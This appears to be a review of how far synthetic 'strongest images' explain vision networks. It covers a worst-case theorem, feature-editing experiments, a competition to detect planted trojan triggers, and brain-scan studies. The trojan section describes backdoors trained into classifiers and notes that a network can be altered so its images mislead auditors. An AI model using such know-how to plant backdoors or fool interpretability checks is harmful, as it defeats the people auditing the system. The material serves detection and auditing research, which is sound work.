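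The theorem assumes a perfect search. For a score s between 0 and 1, the researcher receives the lowest-scoring image, the highest-scoring image, and both scores. The researcher may then use any rule to predict s(x) for a new image x. One rule ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between the two scores. Its error is never more than half the difference between them, because every score lies in that range. According to the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, even if the researcher knows that the score is monotonic, which means that it only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the input values increase.

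An "image" with a single brightness value x between 0 and 1 is enough to see why. Consider two units:

- **Unit A** rises slowly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.5, then steeply to 1 at x = 1.
- **Unit B** rises steeply from 0 at x = 0 to 0.99 at x = 0.5, then slowly to 1 at x = 1.

Units A and B both have their lowest score, 0, for the black image and their highest, 1, for the white one. For medium grey, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.99. The researcher receives the same information about both units, so has to make the same prediction for medium grey. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.49 for each unit, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. Moving the two grey scores closer to 0 and 1 brings this unavoidable error as close to 0.5 as we like.

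The two units also show that you cannot even tell from a unit's highest- and lowest-scoring images whether a new image will score closer to the highest or the lowest. Medium grey barely activates A but almost fully activates B.

The result depends on what the researcher knows about the score in advance. The table gives the smallest worst-case error that any rule could guarantee, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

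| Known about the score | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|
| A neural network computes it | 1/2 |
| It is monotonic | 1/2 |
| It is convex (never above a straight line drawn between two of its points) | At least 1/4 |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Up to 1/2 |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | 0 |

#### Two weighted sums with the same extremes

The failure for weighted sums is surprising, because these are the simplest scores in the report. Take two pixels between 0 and 1 and the scores

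s₁ = 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and s₂ = 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂).

Both reach their highest score, 1, at (1, 0) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 1). But at (1, 1) the first scores 0.99 and the second 0.01. The search pushes every pixel to its limit, so the strongest image shows whether increasing each pixel raises or lowers the score, but not by how much.

An image prior does more here than improve how the image looks. Geirhos and colleagues remark that adding a penalty to the search could make predictions reliable for such scores. If we measure each pixel as its difference from medium grey and subtract the sum of the squared differences from the score, the search for s₁ stops at (0.495, −0.005) and the search for s₂ at (0.005, −0.495). Each result is half the score's weights, so the image now shows that only one pixel matters much. This works because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same for every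 image. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so a penalized search describes the score only near the image where it stops.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks, and it also applies to networks that minimize their average error on training data. But the proof can use data chosen to suit the counterexample, so it does not show that training on ImageNet produces units like A and B. The theorem also does not give the typical error for networks trained on photographs.

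The theorem measures the error on the worst image, but moving the bends in the two curves can make the error large on many images. If unit A stays below 0.01 until x = 0.99, and unit B is above 0.99 from x = 0.01, they differ by at least 0.98 over 98 per cent of the range. Most predictions will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

These curves are very steep near one end, but limiting the steepness improves prediction. If the score can change by at most 1.2 for each unit of x, a curve from 0 to 1 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 in the middle, so predicting 0.5 is wrong by no more than 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the advantage over guessing the midpoint disappears if the limit is at least twice the average slope between the extremes. Ordinary vision networks are probably far above that threshold, because invisible changes to an image can greatly alter their scores. Adversarial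 training reduces the steepness, which fits the finding that it made synthetic images more helpful to people.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. They leave open how often training produces them, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data. The experiments with people suggest that trained units are easier to predict than the worst case, since participants with synthetic images did better than chance when choosing between extreme photographs. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a rule can work for many units as long as it fails for others. Participants' accuracy fell close to chance for photographs only slightly below the top, where the theorem also gives no guarantee.

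Tagade and Rumbelow reply that every evaluation method has this weakness, since two networks can give identical answers on a test set and differ on the next image. They conclude that synthetic images should complement test sets, not replace them. That conclusion is sensible, but they overlook an advantage of random test sets. Testing a network on 10,000 randomly sampled photographs gives its accuracy on other photographs from the same source to within about one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. The strongest image is not a random sample, so it cannot provide such an estimate.

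The theorem also leads to a testable prediction that simpler scores should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues examined 84 units of InceptionV1 for which earlier experiments had measured how well people predicted activations. For each unit, they started searches from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the beginning tended to be easier for people to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relation weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, the distance of the search from a straight line, had almost no correlation with people's accuracy (0.02). This is weak support for the prediction, and Geirhos and colleagues call it preliminary.

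Synthetic images can be more likely to mislead when someone has deliberately altered a network than when it has only been trained. A person with access to the network can make its images misleading while hardly changing its answers to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on such images when examining a network someone else has trained. For networks built in good faith, they recommend using the images to explore ideas rather than confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods.

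Adding the highest-scoring photographs does not solve the problem in theory, because two scores can have the same ten strongest images and still differ on others. Measurements away from the top are more informative. In the example with a single brightness value, running the network once on medium grey distinguishes unit A from unit B. If the score there is 0.01 and scores are known to rise with brightness, every darker image must score between 0 and 0.01. Scores for brighter images remain uncertain until the researcher measures there too. A real unit has far more than one input value, so a few measurements cannot determine its behaviour this precisely. However, photographs from across its range of activations can reveal whole groups of images that the strongest one does not suggest, such as the courts without balls that moderately activated the tennis feature.

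## Independent checks: interventions, planted triggers and brain recordings

Researchers can check what synthetic images suggest about a network in three ways that don't depend on how convincing the images look. They can change a unit's activation and compare the network's outputs, which shows what the network does with that activation. Running more photographs through the network shows only when the unit is active. They can also plant a fault in a network and test whether synthetic images help people find its cause. When a network serves as a model of the visual system, they can show synthetic images made from the network to an animal or a person and measure the response.

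### Suppressing and amplifying a feature

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edit an SAE feature in six steps:

1. Run an activation pattern h through the SAE to get the feature activations and the approximate copy ĥ.
2. Record the copy's error, e = h − ĥ.
3. Lower the chosen feature's activation (suppression) or raise it (amplification).
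4. Decode the edited activations into a new copy, ĥ′.
5. Add the error back, which gives h′ = ĥ′ + e.
6. Run the rest of the network on h and on h′, and compare the outputs.

The fifth step is needed because SAE copies can reduce a network's accuracy even when nobody edits them, as they did in DINOv2. Adding the error back removes this effect. If the edit changes one feature's activation from z to z′, and the feature's decoder vector is w, the result is

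h′ = h + (z′ − z)w.

*From Activation to Intervention* uses the same kind of edit but decodes the edited pattern into a picture. The experiment here instead passes the edited pattern to the network's own later layers, to test how the network uses the feature.

One example used a CLIP vision transformer with a bird classifier on top, and an SAE with 24,576 features. The classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a blue jay. The patches on the bird's wing strongly activated a feature whose top photographs all showed blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This supports the name "blue feathers", because an edit that only damaged the activation pattern could have led to any species.

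For DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label every patch of a scene. They then suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches of a beach picture. The classifier relabelled the "sand" patches as "earth, ground" or "water", while the other labels hardly changed. The researchers take this as a sign that the features work independently.

That conclusion needs a harder test. If suppression sets the feature to zero, it does nothing to a patch where the feature was already zero. Only one transformer layer came after the edit, so the change had little chance to spread to other patches. A more direct test of independence would be to subtract the same multiple of the sand vector from a patch of grass and check that the patch keeps its label. The evidence is also limited to individual examples, which do not show how often such edits fail.

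### Permanent edits to a classifier

*SALVE* changes the network's weights instead of its activations, so the edit applies to every later image. The main experiment used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, that classified pictures into ten ImageNet classes. The SAE took its input from the 512 units just before the final layer. To suppress a feature, the method multiplies each final-layer weight from unit j to class i by a factor between 0 and 1:

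w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|).

Here cⱼ is the entry for unit j in the feature's decoder vector, and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the feature.

Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4, and their weights to the class "church" are 2 and 1. The church score is 2 · 3 + 1 · 4 = 10. If the feature's decoder vector is (0.5, 0.1), an edit with α = 1 reduces the weights to 1 and 0.9, and the score falls to 6.6.

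*SALVE* measures how much a class relies on a feature by finding the value of α at which the class score, excluding the final layer's constant, reaches zero. A quick estimate assumes the score keeps falling at its initial rate. In the example, that rate is 3.4 per unit of α, so the estimate is 10/3.4 ≈ 2.9. The true value is 10, because the first weight reaches zero at α = 2 and the score falls more slowly after that. The estimate's assumption held for most pictures in the ResNet-18 but failed for most in a vision transformer, so *SALVE* also calculates the exact value numerically.

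Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. For a picture with both a church and a golf ball, either suppressing the church feature or amplifying the golf ball feature changed the network's label from "church" to "golf ball". The vision transformer gave similar results, and so did ten SAEs trained from different random starts. In a network with 100 classes, the edits affected other classes more.

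These effects are large, but they reveal little about what the feature detects. The method picks the feature with the strongest average activation for churches, in the layer directly before the answer, so removing that feature should be expected to remove the class. *SALVE* also tested an adapted version of ROME, a weight-editing method from language models. ROME disabled the church class just as well, using the activations from a single photograph and no SAE feature.

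#### A feature shared by two classes

A "tower" feature provides better evidence, because both churches and petrol pumps often activated it. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches. *SALVE* suggests that the network depends on the feature to recognize old, column-shaped pumps, but can recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass. The photographs that activated the feature most strongly would not have revealed this difference on their own.

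The same edit slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and amplifying the tower feature slightly lowered it. *SALVE* concludes that the feature inhibits the "chain saw" class. But accuracy depends on which class has the highest score. If the network had mistaken a few chain saws for petrol pumps, lowering the petrol pump score would correct those mistakes without changing the chain saw score. Comparing the chain saw scores before and after the edit would test this explanation. The edit also shrinks every weight from the units involved, including weights that other features depend on. Subtracting the feature's vector from the activations, without changing the weights, would test whether this explains the result.

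### What a changed output proves

If editing a direction changes the output, this shows that the later layers depend on that direction, at least for the images tested and for an edit of that size. A synthetic image cannot provide this evidence. The test would also reveal a silent unit, because suppressing a unit that is already at zero does not change the output.

Suppressing a feature does not prove that the feature has the right name. The synthetic image for *SALVE*'s golf ball feature shows the texture of a golf ball, and suppressing the feature lowers accuracy on golf balls. But accuracy would also fall if the feature responded to small white spheres. Deciding between the two names would require measuring the feature's response to smooth white balls and to other dimpled surfaces.

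A feature's name can also depend on which pictures a researcher looks at. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature that was active on several pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. No automatic score reliably identifies the features whose names we can trust. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared common measures of SAE quality, such as the accuracy of the copies and the sparsity of the features, with a score for how well a written explanation predicts activations. The measures did not correlate with this score or with each other.

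An edit can also change other features unintentionally. In the two-unit layer from the background section, dogs give the pattern (1, 0), and the SAE's car feature is u₁ + u₂ − 1, with negative results set to zero. Doubling the dog feature in a picture of a dog moves the pattern to (2, 0), which raises the car feature from 0 to 1. If the network then outputs "car", a researcher might wrongly conclude that it uses dogs as evidence for cars. Running the edited pattern through the SAE again would reveal the side effect.

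An edit of the same length in a random direction is a useful control. If random edits turned blue jays into nutcrackers as often as the "blue feathers" edit did, the feature would have no special role in that change.

It is just as hard to interpret a result when suppressing a feature has no effect. Accuracy on churches held steady without the tower feature, and Sharma's aircraft network hardly changed its predictions when features with clear themes were suppressed. The network may not use such a feature, or it may have enough other evidence to do without it. Suppressing several related features at once can help distinguish these cases.

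### Triggers that researchers plant

Nobody knows the correct interpretation of a natural feature in advance, so researchers can instead train a known fault into a network. A common way is to add a trigger, such as a smiley face, to some training images and give those images a wrong label, such as "bullfrog". The network then classifies ordinary pictures normally but tends to label pictures with a smiley face as "bullfrog". This kind of fault is called a trojan. If people can name the trigger after seeing images synthesized from the network, the images have revealed something true about the network.

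*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on this idea. The contest used an ImageNet classifier with 12 publicly known trojans, four of each type. The last column shows how often the trigger produced the intended wrong answer.

| Type of trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley face makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
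| Style applied to the whole picture | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the picture | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each trojan, the entrants produced ten images or captions. One hundred people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Before the competition, people using the best of nine methods chose correctly 49 per cent of the time. RFLA-Gen2, an entry by Yun and colleagues, set a new record. It trains an image generator to produce patches that make the network give the target answer when they appear in other pictures, and it penalizes patches that look like the target class.

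This penalty addresses a weakness of ordinary activation maximization. If the natural features of "bullfrog" can raise the class score by 20 and the smiley face can raise it by 12, a search for the highest score will tend to show a frog. Tagade and Rumbelow met this problem with their entry, Prototype Generation. Maximizing the class logit tended to hide the triggers behind natural features, so they switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but natural features still dominated many of their images.

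#### The four secret triggers

The network also contained four trojans whose triggers only the organizers knew. Entrants could use any method to identify these triggers. The table lists their guesses, with the target class in brackets after each trigger.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
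| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Some of the wrong guesses make sense as natural features of the target class. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with a punching bag. SNAFUE may therefore have found something true about the network other than the planted fault.

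TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, which identified all four triggers, both compared the altered network with a normal one. TextCAVs tests words instead of synthesizing images. It uses CLIP to turn each word into a direction v in the space of the network's activations h, then calculates how fast the class score s rises along that direction, v · ∂s/∂h. Words whose directions raise the score much faster in the altered network than in the normal one are likely triggers. The comparison filters out the natural features of the class, which both networks share.

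FEUD and Prototype Generation each found three of the four without such a comparison, which is good evidence that synthetic images can reveal an unknown cause. But the entrants knew their own methods well, so the result is better evidence of what specialists can do with the images than of what an ordinary viewer can learn from them. Crowd workers, who had the much easier task of choosing from eight options, still missed about half the triggers with the best earlier method.

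People struggled to identify style triggers, but at least one method worked for each patch and natural-object trigger. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be unable to show a style clearly, or that people may not recognize a style when they see it.

### Whether planted triggers resemble natural faults

Casper and colleagues accept that many real faults may not resemble trojans, and they describe the test as a basic sanity check. A method that cannot find a smiley face that nearly always changes the network's answer is unlikely to find a subtler fault, but finding the smiley face is weaker evidence that the method will find real faults.

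The object triggers are closest in strength to natural faults. They worked 31 to 43 per cent of the time, or 18 to 40 per cent for the secret ones. Carter and colleagues used their activation atlas to find patches that fool a network nobody had tampered with, such as a baseball that made it label a grey whale as a great white shark. Those patches changed about 40 per cent of the network's answers.

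The planted trigger is easier to notice than a natural one, though, because it is unrelated to its class. A spoon looks out of place in a synthetic image of a lawn mower, whereas a baseball's stitching at least resembles a shark's mouth. Grass would look normal in the lawn mower image, even if the network relied on it so heavily that it missed mowers on pavement. A natural fault may also have no single trigger that fits into a list of eight options.

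Comparison with a normal network is also less useful for natural faults. If a fault comes from the training photographs, a second network trained on the same photographs will probably have it too, and the comparison will remove the fault along with the legitimate features. Comparison should work better when the two networks were trained on different collections of photographs.

A closer test would create the fault through the data alone. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when they changed which school bus photographs formed a class and saw the difference in the synthetic images. Researchers could, for example, train one network on photographs of mowers that always stand on grass and another on photographs of mowers with varied backgrounds, then ask people which network depends on grass. They would determine the correct answer by testing both networks on new photographs.

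### Measuring a brain's response

Neuroscientists use activation maximization to find out what a part of the visual system responds to. In the most direct approach, the score for each image is the brain's recorded response, as in Wang and Ponce's searches with monkeys. When they compared two image generators, they showed each picture for 100 milliseconds and mixed the two sets at random, so that changes in the monkey's alertness or the recording quality would affect both equally.

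This direct approach is impractical with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual way to measure brain activity in people. An fMRI scanner measures slow changes in blood oxygen, not individual nerve impulses, so a search with thousands of steps would take far too long. Researchers instead fit an encoding model that predicts brain responses from a vision network's activations. They search for an image that maximizes the predicted response, then show it to a person in the scanner.

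The last step is essential because the search can exploit errors in the model. If a faint pattern of static raises the predicted response of a face area, the search will add it, just as it adds static for a unit in a classifier. We have no reason to expect a real face area to respond to that pattern.

#### Images for five brain regions

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used brain recordings from people watching film clips. They ran the frames through Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and reduced the activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the measured response, with a penalty on large weights. The weighted sums act as one more layer of the network, so the researchers could apply the search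 from *Feature Visualization* directly.

They made images for V3, an early visual area, and for four later regions that respond to objects (LO), faces (FFA), bodies (EBA) and scenes (RSC), then showed them to two people in a brain scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant for EBA, FFA and RSC in the first person, but only for FFA in the second.

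In another experiment, the researchers averaged the predictions for four people and showed the resulting images to four others. V3, EBA and FFA responded significantly more to the images made for them. RSC differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The images therefore captured preferences that people share, most clearly for faces.

These are real measurements, so errors in the model cannot explain them, but they compare synthetic images only with each other. An image made for the face area activates that area more than an image made for scenes does. It may not activate the area more than a photograph of a face would, and some of its details may contribute nothing. Removing one detail at a time and scanning people again would test whether each detail matters.

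#### Individual preferences and the amygdala

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) searched for images tailored to one person's brain. Their method adjusts a list of numbers that describes an image's content, and a diffusion model then turns the finished list into a picture. The picture may lose what the search achieved, so they checked it with a second encoding model, based on CLIP, that the search had not used.

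For each of six brain regions in each of eight people, the researchers kept the 50 synthetic images with the highest predicted responses. In all six regions, these images resembled each other more within one person than between people. The differences between people also matched those in the photographs with the highest predicted responses, most clearly in the face area, where the correlation was 0.80. For example, two people's top-ranked photographs often showed young children, and so did their synthetic images. When the researchers ranked the photographs by measured responses instead, the match was significant only in the face area.

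They also made images to change activity in the amygdala, a structure that is not mainly visual, and scanned people whose data they had not used before. The measured responses were consistent with the predictions, which suggests the approach can work in regions where researchers have no clear idea in advance of what an effective image should contain.

#### Images that separate a network's layers

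Synthetic images can also help match the layers of a network to regions of the brain. Photographs are poorly suited to this because two photographs that are similar in one layer tend to be similar in neighbouring layers too. In *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025) therefore synthesized 16 images whose pattern of similarities differed as much as possible between 12 layers of InceptionV1. For instance, image A might be similar to B but not C in an early layer, and to C but not B in a late one.

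Thirty people saw the images in a scanner, and the researchers looked for brain areas where the similarities between responses matched those of a particular layer. Most layers matched limited areas, and these overlapped less than they did with photographs. However, the phot results came from a different data set, with other people and a stronger scanner, which could also affect the overlap. Peng and colleagues then developed a statistical method that separated the layers about as well using photographs, by removing whatever the other layers could explain, so synthetic images are not the only way to tell layers apart.

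### When another model provides the response

Scanning people is expensive, so many studies use a second model in place of the brain. A November 2026 paper is an example. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, present Vis-Lens, which generates images that should raise or lower activity in a chosen region. It trains a small network to turn an image's CLIP embedding into a code and back. During training, images that strongly activate the region move towards one point in the space of codes, and images that strongly reduce its activity move towards another. To edit a picture, the method moves its code z part of the way to one of these points, μ:

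z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z.

An image generator then turns the result into a picture. The earlier method BrainACTIV uses a single direction in CLIP's space to raise the response and the opposite direction to lower it. The table compares the predicted changes. The first four regions have well-known preferences, while the last three are less well understood.

| Region | Raise: Vis-Lens | Raise: BrainACTIV | Lower: Vis-Lens | Lower: BrainACTIV |
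|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA (faces) | 1.052 | 1.155 | −0.660 | 0.213 |
| FFA (faces) | 0.891 | 0.976 | −0.580 | −0.484 |
| EBA (bodies) | 0.963 | 1.160 | −0.810 | −0.669 |
| OPA (scenes) | 0.699 | 0.699 | −0.824 | −0.172 |
| TE2p | 0.242 | 0.207 | −0.136 | 0.149 |
| IP0 | 0.498 | 0.463 | −0.699 | 0.186 |
| IP1 | 0.153 | 0.044 | −0.073 | 0.092 |

Vis-Lens clearly outperforms BrainACTIV only at lowering the response. BrainACTIV raised the predicted response in four of the seven regions where it was meant to lower it. This suggests that the images a region responds to least do not simply lie in the opposite direction from those it responds to most.

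All these figures are predictions from a simulator that uses features from DINO, not CLIP, so an image that merely exploits a quirk of CLIP should not score well. Simulators fitted to a different person gave broadly similar results. But the simulators and Vis-Lens were trained on the same collection of brain recordings, so they may share errors that come from its choice of photographs. Zhao and colleagues say they ran their study entirely by computer, and they propose testing the images on people next.

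#### Comparison with known brain regions

Bladon and Bent also made no new recordings, but they compared their images with what neuroscientists already know. They studied TRIBE v2, an encoding model that predicts activity across the cortex from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. For each of seven regions, they ran five searches from different random starts. Each search maximized the predicted response of the target region minus the average response elsewhere, because maximizing the target alone tended to raise the predicted responses of many regions at once.

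The patterns in the images increased in scale and complexity from V1 to V4. Images for the face area showed facial features, and those for PPA, a region that responds to places, showed straight, parallel lines. Images for MT, which responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though every search produced a still image. Bladon and Bent point out that still pictures of moving things also activate this area in people.

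Some regions were not clearly separate in the model. The image for V3 gave a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179). Bladon and Bent are also cautious about the lines for PPA, which do not look like places.

Known preferences are a useful check because nothing in the search specified that one region prefers faces and another motion. However, the researchers knew which region each image belonged to, and streaks are easier to see as motion when you expect motion. In a blind test, neuroscientists would match unlabelled images to the seven regions, and guessing would be right one time in seven.

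In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) extended the search to two-second videos, which can separate real motion from streaks that only suggest it. Their program combines and alters text prompts for a video generator and keeps the prompts whose videos have the highest predicted responses. The predicted response to the finished video was higher than the response to its first frame shown as a still, by 0.61 in MT but only 0.14 in the face area. This supports the idea that MT depends more on real motion, but the check is not fully independent, because the encoding model also uses V-JEPA 2 and nobody measured a brain's response to the videos.

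#### The strongest image and the clearest one

The five searches for the face area in TRIBE v2 all produced facial features, but the clearest face, with a distinct eye, nose and mouth, did not have the highest predicted response. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing examples by looking at several results instead of taking the one with the highest activation. They did this in their own overview, where they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced, so the overview makes the typical result look somewhat better than it was.

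A score can rise without the face becoming clearer. A colour image scored 0.343, compared with 0.339 for the best grey one, but it had fine coloured texture over the face, and Bladon and Bent attribute part of its score to this texture. Both images scored about four times as high as a photograph of a face, which scored 0.080. However, Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, and another might have scored much higher.

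Choosing the clearest image makes the result easier to understand but favours what the researcher expects to see. A brain scan could settle which image better represents the region. If people's face areas responded more to the clearest face than to the highest-scoring image, the model would have been wrong to predict more activation for the latter. If the highest-scoring image produced the stronger response, its less face-like details would be worth studying.
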